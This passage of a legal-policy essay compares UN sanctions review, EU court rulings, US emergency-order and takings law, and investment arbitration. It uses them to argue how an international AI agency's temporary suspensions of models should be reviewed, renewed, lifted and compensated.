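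The Security Council created the Office of the Ombudsperson in December 2009, fifteen months after that judgment, and strengthened it in June 2011 (UN Security Council, 2015). The Ombudsperson, who must be independent of every government, collects information from states, questions the person concerned and reports to the committee. Under the original rules, the committee could ignore the report, and one member could still keep a name on the list. Since 2011 the Ombudsperson has also recommended whether to remove the name. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off after 60 days unless every committee member votes to keep it or one member refers the case to the Security Council.

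A single member can therefore no longer keep somebody on the list by objecting in the committee. A permanent member could still do so by referring the case to the Council and using its veto there. The United Nations said in 2024 that the committee had never overturned a recommendation.

By 26 September 2024 the committee had decided 102 petitions after a full review by the Ombudsperson. It granted 71 of them, or about 70%, and removed 66 people and 28 organisations (UN Office of the Ombudsperson, *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson*, 2024). At least one more petition succeeded in June 2025 (UN Security Council, *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry*, 2025). These figures do not mean that 70% of the listings were mistakes, because people with strong cases are more likely to apply and the Ombudsperson asks only whether a person belongs on the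 list today. Someone who has cut ties with al-Qaida no longer does. But before 2009 most of these people would have had little chance of removal if a single government objected.

The office is still far from being a court. It does not review the original decision to list someone, and it acknowledges in its report that people get no due process when the committee first lists them. It cannot compel evidence. In the two cases that ended during the six months covered by the report, seven states did not answer its questions, and some governments that had proposed a name sent only their opinion. The Ombudsperson at the time, Richard Malanjum, a former chief justice of Malaysia, wrote that full autonomy from the UN's administration "has not been achieved". The UN's cash shortage was also making it harder for him to travel to interview petitioners. The office has no deputy, and for almost a year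 from August 2017 it had no Ombudsperson.

The Security Council also renews the Ombudsperson's mandate only a few years at a time, currently until June 2027, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*. The mandate covers only the list for al-Qaida and Islamic State, so people on other UN lists must use the weaker focal point. In 2012 Ben Emmerson, the UN's special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, called for the office to become an adjudicator whose decisions are binding, but the Council has not agreed. It did decide in 2024 that petitioners should receive the Ombudsperson's report on them, with only security-sensitive passages blacked out.

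The procedure is also slow. The Ombudsperson sent Yassine Chekkouri's petition to the committee on 23 June 2023, spent six months gathering information and four more in dialogue, and then submitted a report. The committee removed Chekkouri from its sanctions list on 23 August 2024, fourteen months after the process began. An AI agency that copied this timetable would finish reviewing a 30-day order more than a year after the order expired.

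The European courts did not accept the new office as a substitute for their own review. In 2013 the Court of Justice held that the improved UN procedure still did not guarantee effective judicial protection. The Court has never deferred to the UN as the European Court of Human Rights deferred to the EU in *Bosphorus*.

### The danger of many vetoes

The governments that opposed Kadi had a serious argument. Article 25 of the UN Charter obliges members to carry out the Security Council's decisions, and Article 103 gives duties under the Charter priority over those under any other treaty. The United Kingdom told the court that this priority extended even to the EU's constitutional principles. France and the Netherlands said that EU judges had no power to review the Council's decisions. If European judges may refuse to apply a resolution because it conflicts with their own constitution, judges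 in Russia or Iran may do the same under theirs. Sanctions do not provide much collective security if each of 193 legal systems can set them aside.

In January 2010 the UK Supreme Court quashed two British orders that froze assets under UN Security Council resolutions, because Parliament had not clearly authorised ministers to interfere so deeply with basic rights. Two weeks later, Parliament passed emergency legislation to keep most of the freezes in place. That year the legal scholar Gráinne de Búrca compared *Kadi* to *Medellín*, in which the US Supreme Court had refused to enforce a ruling of the International Court of Justice. Europeans who had criticised the American judges for putting domestic law first were now applauding their own judges for a similar decision.

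There is also the practical objection that governments may share less intelligence with the Security Council, or propose fewer names, if a court can demand the evidence and lift the freeze when it does not arrive. They share intelligence on the understanding that it will stay secret. The 2013 ruling made this problem worse, because the EU can provide a missing hearing itself but cannot produce evidence that another government refuses to hand over.

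The al-Qaida sanctions survived all these judgments. The EU relisted Kadi within three months, and the Security Council gained a removal procedure that made the list easier to defend. Much of this depended on which courts were refusing. European courts publish their reasons and have no particular interest in protecting a Saudi businessman, so the Council could identify their objections and address some of them. A court under pressure to protect a national AI champion could raise the same fundamental rights objections even if no safeguards would satisfy it.

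The objection is therefore stronger for AI than it was for sanctions. The best protection against it is a treaty that lists the grounds on which a national court may refuse to apply an order, such as missing reasons, undisclosed evidence or an obvious factual error. A court that refused on any other ground would put its state in breach, and the other members could respond. Without such a list, each court would choose its own grounds.

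### What would earn a court's deference

The judgments show fairly clearly what courts look for. The table compares those criteria with the UN's al-Qaida sanctions and with the MIRI draft, which lets a technical body pause training runs.

| What courts look for | UN in 2008 | UN now | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the target | None required | A published summary, then most of the Ombudsperson's report | None required |
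| A chance to argue its own case | No | Yes, before the Ombudsperson | No, only through a government |
| An independent assessor | No | Yes | No |
| Power to end the measure | Committee, with a veto for each member | Committee, which must be unanimous to reject a removal, or the Council | Technical body, or a veto by the United States or China |
| Review of the original decision | No | No | No |

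The MIRI draft offers roughly the same due process protections as the UN sanctions system did when Kadi won his case, so a European court would probably treat a pause order in the same way. The fact that the order binds only states would probably not prevent this, because the Security Council's resolution in *Kadi* also bound only states, and the judges reviewed the European measure that implemented it.

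An AI agency with an ombudsperson would fare better before the European Court of Human Rights than before the EU Court of Justice. If the agency's orders left states no discretion, the human rights court would ask whether protection inside the agency was comparable to the Convention's, and an independent office with access to the evidence might come close. The Court of Justice would expect review by a judge. To satisfy both courts, the agency would need a standing tribunal whose members governments could not dismiss, with access to all the evidence and the power to annul an order on the ground that the agency should never have issued it. The power to make recommendations would not be enough, even if the agency always followed them.

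Exemptions would also make a court less likely to call an AI order disproportionate. In 2008 the Court of Justice accepted that freezing assets could in principle be justified, partly because the people affected could apply for money to pay for food, rent, medicine and lawyers. An AI order could let hospitals and security teams keep using the model under supervision. To write such exemptions, the agency would have to think in advance about whom the order would hurt.

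An agency also has to meet these conditions from the start. The German court took twelve years to trust the European courts, and the UN created the Ombudsperson's office eight years after Kadi was listed. If the first company under an AI suspension order had no tribunal to hear its case, it would have good reason to challenge the order in other courts, as Kadi did.

### How far the sanctions cases apply to AI

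When the Court of Justice found in 2008 that the freeze on Kadi's assets violated his property rights, it relied partly on the freeze having lasted nearly seven years. A 30-day suspension of one product is a much lighter burden, so a court might uphold an AI order that gave the developer less protection. But the EU had also violated Kadi's right to be heard by having no procedure for telling him anything, and that violation did not depend on how long the freeze lasted. A short suspension would not excuse the same omission by an AI agency, particularly if the agency could renew the order.

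A developer would not lose merely because it was a company. Companies brought the Bosphorus and Montana Management cases, and an organisation called Al Barakaat won alongside Kadi in 2008. A large developer would find it harder to win sympathy, because it would not be stuck in an enclave or branded a terrorist, and it could pay its lawyers from other income. A judge weighing its lost sales against a threat to hospitals might require only written reasons and a quick check of the facts. A small developer with one model would be closer to Bosphorus, the airline that lost its aircraft.

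Two other differences favour the developer. An ordinary AI treaty would not have the priority that Article 103 gives to the UN Charter, so a judge could refuse to apply an order without defying the Security Council. The evidence is also easier to test, because a second laboratory can repeat an evaluation on the version of the model that is on sale, whereas nobody could rerun the alleged events at a Bosnian bank. Judges who required the Commission to prove that old meetings took place would have no reason to require less proof from an AI agency.

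Refusing to apply a suspension order would, however, have worse consequences than refusing to apply an asset freeze. When a court in one country lifts an asset freeze, it mainly releases the money held there. If a German court lifted a suspension and the model ran on servers in Germany, users all over the world could reach it again, including any who were attacking a bank in Barbados, so one judge could in effect end the order for every member. The treaty could reduce this risk by requiring a national court to put its doubts to the agency's tribunal first and giving the tribunal 48 hours to answer. Germany's constitutional court consulted the Court of Justice in this way before rejecting its ruling on the European Central Bank's bond purchases. A national court could still refuse after that, but it would have seen the evidence, and the agency would have had a chance to withdraw a mistaken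 order itself.

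## How a suspension ends and who pays for a mistaken one

Most suspensions will end without a court striking them down. A treaty can give each order an expiry date, let the agency renew the order on fresh evidence, or provide for the model's release once the developer has met stated conditions. Delay costs the company money when an order lasts until somebody lifts it, but works against the agency when the order expires automatically, because the agency must then act to keep the model off the market.

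### Expiry and renewal

The US Clean Air Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) order a polluter to stop without going to a judge, but only briefly. The EPA must normally sue to stop pollution that presents "an imminent and substantial endangerment", according to OpenJurist's *42 USC 7603*. It may issue its own order only where a lawsuit would not protect people promptly enough. The order takes effect at once and lasts at most 60 days, according to the official text on GovInfo. If the EPA sues within that time, the order continues for another 14 days, or longer if the court agrees.

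The EPA used this power in May 2021 against the Limetree Bay oil refinery in the US Virgin Islands, after an accident sprayed oil droplets over nearby homes. The government sued on 12 July, just before the order would have lapsed.

Under this rule, the agency has to go to court if it wants more time. An AI treaty could likewise let the regulator suspend a model for 30 days on its own authority, and for longer only with a tribunal's permission. That would help small developers most, because a judge would see the evidence even if the company could not afford to sue. The right length for the initial suspension depends on how long the regulator needs to prepare its case. Until 1990 the Clean Air Act gave the EPA only 24 hours before it had to sue, which is very little time to document a complicated danger.

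Perez recommends that emergency orders against AI systems expire after a short period set by statute unless the authority makes "a fresh showing of necessity". ESMA's short-selling measures similarly lapse unless ESMA renews them. Renewal would be a formality if the authority could resubmit its original test results. By the thirtieth day the developer will usually have changed its safeguards, so the authority should have to repeat the test on the version the developer now wants to sell. If the developer refuses access for that test, the refusal should be enough to justify renewal, because otherwise a company could wait out the month and relaunch a dangerous model.

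American legislators have not yet adopted either idea for AI. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to slow, suspend or shut down a system after a serious incident. The developer could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and would get a decision within five days, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. Perez points out that the bill sets no time limit on the order and no conditions for lifting it.

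### Release after a fix

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX shows how release conditions work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned the aircraft on 13 March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people. China had banned it two days earlier, and the EU's regulator one day earlier. The FAA's order, published on GovInfo, had no end date and was to last until the agency found that the ban was "no longer necessary to address an emergency".

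The main fault was in flight-control software that could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor. The FAA's review took 20 months. According to the FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2022), the agency approved Boeing's instructions for modifying the aircraft on 17 November 2020. The next day it set minimum pilot training, issued a directive listing the repairs and lifted the ban. Existing American aircraft still needed the repairs before they could fly again.

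The FAA required proof that the known fault no longer threatened passengers. As Perez notes, it did not wait for the accident investigations to finish or for anyone to assign blame. An AI agency could do the same. The staged return of Anthropic's models in June 2026 roughly followed this course, though no law required it.

Software safeguards are harder to certify than an aircraft repair, because nobody can prove that users will never find another way round them. If the agency in the 30-day example promised to lift its order when the model was "safe", it might never have to lift it. A workable condition would name the weakness and the test, for example that the safeguards must stop the known technique in 99 of 100 attempts the developer has not seen. The agency should write this condition into the order on the first day, so that it cannot demand more each time the company succeeds. The order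 should also name who will check the repair. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the original certification work on the 737 MAX, so passengers had reason to want somebody else to check the fix.

Countries may also disagree about whether a repair is good enough. The FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) let foreign aircraft enter American airspace if their own authority required the same changes or an alternative at least as safe. China approved the repaired aircraft only in December 2021, more than a year after the United States. An international agency could lift its suspension and let members keep national bans. This would respect sovereignty, but a member could use its ban to protect a local competitor.

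Release conditions work best when the suspension also has an expiry date. A developer that repaired its safeguards in a week could have the suspension lifted in the second week, and one that could not satisfy the agency would still know when its case had to go before a judge.

### An order that comes back

An expiry date protects the company only if the agency cannot impose the suspension again. In 2010 a court blocked a suspension issued by the US Department of the Interior, and the department then issued the same suspension again.

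On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and starting an oil leak. On 28 May Interior Secretary Ken Salazar suspended new deepwater drilling for six months, which stopped work on 33 wells. According to the safety report behind the suspension, seven experts had reviewed its recommendations, but five of them had never reviewed or agreed to the six-month ban. Hornbeck, which ran supply vessels for the rigs, sued with about 40 other companies on 7 June. Fifteen days later a district judge blocked the suspension because the department had not properly explained why every rig should stop. Judge Leslie Southwick (2013) later recounted the dispute for a federal appeals court in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar*.

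Salazar announced the same day that he would issue a new order. The following week, an official told the industry at a meeting that a second suspension was coming, and at least one company lawyer took this as a warning not to spend money on restarting. On 12 July Salazar withdrew the first order and issued another that was the same "in scope and substance". He supported it with more than 6,000 pages of documents, but the district judge later noted that nearly every statement in it could have come from material available before the first order. Salazar lifted the second suspension in October, a few weeks before the original six-month suspension would have ended.

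The district judge held the department in contempt of court in February 2011 and later ordered it to pay about $530,000 in legal fees and costs. The appeals court reversed that decision by two votes to one in 2013. The injunction had barred the department from enforcing the May order, and the July order was a different document. The original ruling also rested on the department's failure to explain itself, which it could try to correct. Southwick wrote that this would have been "a very different case" if the district judge had ruled that Salazar lacked the power to suspend drilling. Judge Jennifer Elrod warned in dissent that the decision might encourage parties to find creative ways round court orders. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. According to the companies' petition, summarised in SCOTUSblog's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, LLC v. Jewell* (2013), appeals courts disagreed about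 whether judges could punish conduct that defeats an injunction's purpose without breaching its wording.

The department deserves some sympathy. Oil was still flowing into the Gulf when it lost in court, and even a badly explained order may be necessary. If a court annulled an AI suspension because the agency had omitted its reasons, few people would want to punish the agency by making it leave a dangerous model running for months.

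A treaty could allow for this without allowing what Salazar did. After a court has blocked an order, the agency should need the tribunal's permission before it imposes any measure with the same practical effect on the same model or a close successor. If the court blocked the order because it lacked an explanation, the tribunal could give permission within 48 hours. If the court found the evidence too weak, the agency would have to produce evidence it did not have when it issued the first order. Days already served should count towards the 30-day limit. The rule should also apply when the Commission replaces an annulled interim order with an Article 93 request, since the developer would lose the same sales either way.

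### Claiming damages from the EU

A company that loses sales under a mistaken order does not get them back when the order is lifted. Article 340 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the EU to compensate for damage its institutions cause, but the claimant must prove unlawful conduct, actual damage and a causal link between them (Kunst 2026, *Frontex before the EU Courts*).

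An unlawful suspension entitles the developer to compensation only if the institution committed a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that gives rights to individuals. When the institution has wide discretion, judges ask whether it manifestly and gravely disregarded the limits of that discretion. A simple breach may be enough if it has little or no discretion. An AI regulator would have wide discretion in judging how dangerous a model is, so it would probably not have to pay for an honest scientific mistake. It would have no discretion about a duty to give the developer its test results, so a simple breach of that duty could make it liable.

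The delivery company UPS proved that the Commission had committed a serious breach but still lost its claim for compensation. In January 2013 the Commission banned UPS's takeover of a rival, TNT Express, after relying on an economic model whose final version it had not shown UPS. The courts annulled the ban, and UPS claimed €1.742 billion, mostly for lost profit. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the General Court found that withholding the final model was a sufficiently serious breach, because the Commission had little or no discretion about disclosing it. But the judges rejected the claim for lack of a causal link, and UPS lost its appeal in December 2023. UPS had abandoned the bid once the ban came, so the Commission's error was "not the determining cause" of the lost profit, in the court's words quoted by Air Freight News' *UPS loses EU court bid for compensation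 over botched merger veto*.

That reasoning could hurt a developer that cooperates. If the Commission asked it to withdraw a model and it did so at once, the Commission could later argue that the withdrawal was the company's own choice. If the developer replaced a suspended model with a new one, the Commission might make the same argument about the old model's lost sales. The developer should therefore have its lawyers state in writing that it is acting only because of the order, and it should keep the old model ready to return.

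Grail, an American company that makes cancer tests, is suing for damages in a case that tests how far the EU must pay for acting without authority. The Commission investigated and then prohibited Illumina's purchase of Grail, and imposed interim measures during the process. In September 2024 the Court of Justice held that the Commission had no jurisdiction over the deal (Girardet, Saha and colleagues, 2024, *Top EU Court Annuls European Commission Block of Illumina/Grail Acquisition*). The Commission withdrew its decisions three days later. Grail had also challenged some of the interim measures, but the General Court (2025) closed that case without a ruling because nothing remained to annul. On 1 April 2026 Grail sued for €33 million plus interest (Crofts, 2026, *Grail seeks EU damages, costs over illegal veto on Illumina deal*). The result matters for AI because a developer that argued that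 the Commission's 2026 regulation exceeded the AI Act would be making a similar claim.

Claims occasionally succeed, though often for small sums. Latham & Watkins' *GCEU Awards €50,000 in Non‑Material Damages for Unlawful OLAF Data Disclosure* describes an October 2025 award to a scientist whose personal information had appeared in a press release from the EU's anti-fraud office. In July 2026 the Court of Justice made some claims easier to prove. A leaked report from the same office had damaged an organisation, which could not show who leaked it. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest July 2026* (2026), the judges counted this uncertainty against the Commission because it was best placed to trace the leak. A developer could argue for the same approach if an agency had lost the records showing which version of a model its evaluators tested.

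Claims for damages succeed so rarely that a court should not refuse interim relief just because the company can claim damages later. Judges should therefore give lost sales more weight when deciding whether to pause an order.

### Temporary bans under American law

American law separates a suspended company's claim to have the order cancelled from its claim for compensation. A court can cancel an unlawful order under the Administrative Procedure Act, but the Act does not provide for money damages. If the order is lawful, the company can argue that the government has taken its property for public use, for which the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation".

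The leading case on temporary bans concerned land around Lake Tahoe, on the border of California and Nevada. From 1981 a regional agency stopped most building there while it wrote a plan to protect the lake from polluted runoff. Several hundred owners sued. After 18 years of litigation, the US Supreme Court held in 2002 that two bans lasting 32 months in total did not automatically require compensation, according to Dumas, in *Supreme Court Reaffirms the Importance of Land-Use Planning*. Courts must weigh the length of the delay along with all the other circumstances, including the economic harm and the owner's reasonable expectations.

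The dissent would not help a developer much either. Chief Justice Rehnquist (2002), in *Supreme Court Dissenting Opinion III*, wanted the agency to pay because he counted the ban as lasting nearly six years, but he accepted that governments need not pay for ordinary delays in deciding about land. A 30-day suspension is far shorter than the bans the justices disagreed about. The Court has also protected land more strongly than commercial goods, whose owners should expect regulation. An open-ended order would give a developer a better claim, particularly if its only model stayed off the market for more than a year.

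### Foreign investors and the state that obeyed

A foreign developer may also be able to bring a claim under an investment treaty. These treaties let companies from one country take another country's government to arbitration if it expropriates their property or treats them unfairly. Not every pair of countries has one. The United States, for example, has such treaties with several eastern EU members but not with Germany or France. The claim is always against the state, even if the state was carrying out someone else's order.

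In November 1995 Canada closed its border to exports of PCBs, a toxic industrial waste, for about 16 months. S.D. Myers, an Ohio company that had planned to treat Canadian waste, brought a claim under the North American Free Trade Agreement. Canada defended the closure partly by citing its duties under the Basel Convention, a treaty on hazardous waste. The arbitrators found that Canada had mainly wanted to protect its own waste companies, and awarded S.D. Myers about C$6 million plus interest. They did not treat the temporary closure as an expropriation.

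A government that enforced a binding AI suspension would have a better defence than Canada had, because it would have had no choice. But arbitrators apply the investment treaty, and they could rule that the government had accepted both sets of duties and must pay for the conflict between them. A state could oppose an AI order, lose the vote, carry the order out anyway, as Ireland's regulator did with the ban on Meta, and then have to pay the developer damages. The members of an AI treaty could agree that obeying the agency never breaches their investment treaties with one another. The agreement would not bind other countries, so a developer based in one of them could still bring a claim.

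### Who should pay

The fairest general rule is that whoever made the decision pays for it. The Court of Justice applied this rule in 1986, after the Commission had told a German agency to refuse import licences for manioc, a starchy root. The Court held that the importer could seek damages from the Commission, because the agency had only followed instructions.

Responsibility is less clear when an agency and a member state both have duties. In two judgments in December 2025, the Court of Justice held that Frontex, the EU border agency, could not avoid responsibility for its own obligations by blaming a member state. One case concerned a Syrian family of six whom Greece had returned to Turkey in 2016 on a flight that Frontex coordinated. Frontex should have checked that there was a written return decision for each passenger. As Kunst explains, the court left open whether an agency and a state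 can be liable for the same damage, and it sent both cases back to the General Court.

An AI treaty should let a developer sue without first having to work out who was at fault. The developer could bring one claim against the agency, which would have to waive its immunity from suit for such claims. The agency could then recover the money from any member government that had made its own mistake, such as cutting off hospitals that the order exempted or supplying false intelligence about who was using the model. Deep-seabed law already makes the international body liable for damage its wrongful acts cause to mining companies.

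Compensation could be much larger than an international agency's budget. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion that earned half of it from one model would lose more than €800 million in revenue during a 30-day suspension. Barbados might reasonably object to helping compensate one of the world's richest companies. Under EU banking law, banks pay into the Single Resolution Fund, which helps to manage bank failures and can compensate shareholders and creditors who lose more than they would have in an ordinary insolvency. Large AI developers could pay for a similar fund instead, since they are the most likely to claim from it.

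### Careless orders and necessary ones

Supporters of liability argue that an agency will suspend models too readily if others bear all the costs. Its officials will face public anger if they ignore a warning that turns out to be true, but may face little if they suspend a harmless model for a month. Having to pay for mistakes would give them a reason to run another test before acting.

The opposing argument is that the agency would pay for stopping a model by mistake but not for failing to stop a dangerous one, because victims of a cyberattack would find it very hard to prove that an earlier order would have prevented it. Since only a mistaken suspension could cost the agency €800 million, a cautious director would wait for certainty, which may come only after the attack. The General Court reasoned similarly in 2007, in a case about another blocked merger, when it warned that paying for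 every error could inhibit the Commission's work as a competition regulator.

Both arguments assume that agencies respond to money as companies do. The law professor Daryl Levinson questioned this in 2000, arguing that governments pay damages with taxpayers' money and respond mainly to political pressure. If Levinson is right, liability would deter careless and necessary orders less than either side expects, and the better reason for compensation is fairness to the company that bore the cost of protecting the public.

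A few legal systems compensate people harmed by reasonable mistakes. Under the law of the sea, a warship may stop and board a foreign merchant ship that it reasonably suspects of piracy. If the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it, the owner receives compensation, even though the boarding was lawful. In May 2011, during a deadly outbreak of *E. coli*, health officials in Hamburg wrongly blamed Spanish cucumbers. The cucumbers carried a different strain, and the source was sprouts. The EU set aside €210 million for vegetable growers whose sales had collapsed. The growers did not have to prove that anyone had acted unlawfully.

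| Source of the claim | If the stop was unlawful | If it was lawful but mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| EU law | Damages for a sufficiently serious breach that directly caused the loss | Almost never anything |
| US law | Usually cancellation of the order, without damages | Compensation only if the order amounts to a taking |
| Investment treaty | Damages from the state if it breached the treaty | Usually nothing |
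| Law of the sea, boarding a ship | Compensation | Compensation, unless the ship's conduct justified the suspicion |

An AI treaty could borrow from both approaches by making payment depend on the kind of mistake. If the agency tested the wrong version, ignored its own procedure or kept a model suspended after the developer had met the release conditions, it should pay the full proven loss. Such errors are easy to avoid, so liability for them should not deter the agency from issuing a necessary order. The developer in the 30-day example would recover its lost sales under this rule, because the agency could have compared the two versions before it acted. If the agency followed its rules and reasonably overestimated the danger, the fund could cover the developer's direct costs, such as customer refunds and the staff who worked on the repair, but not its lost profits.
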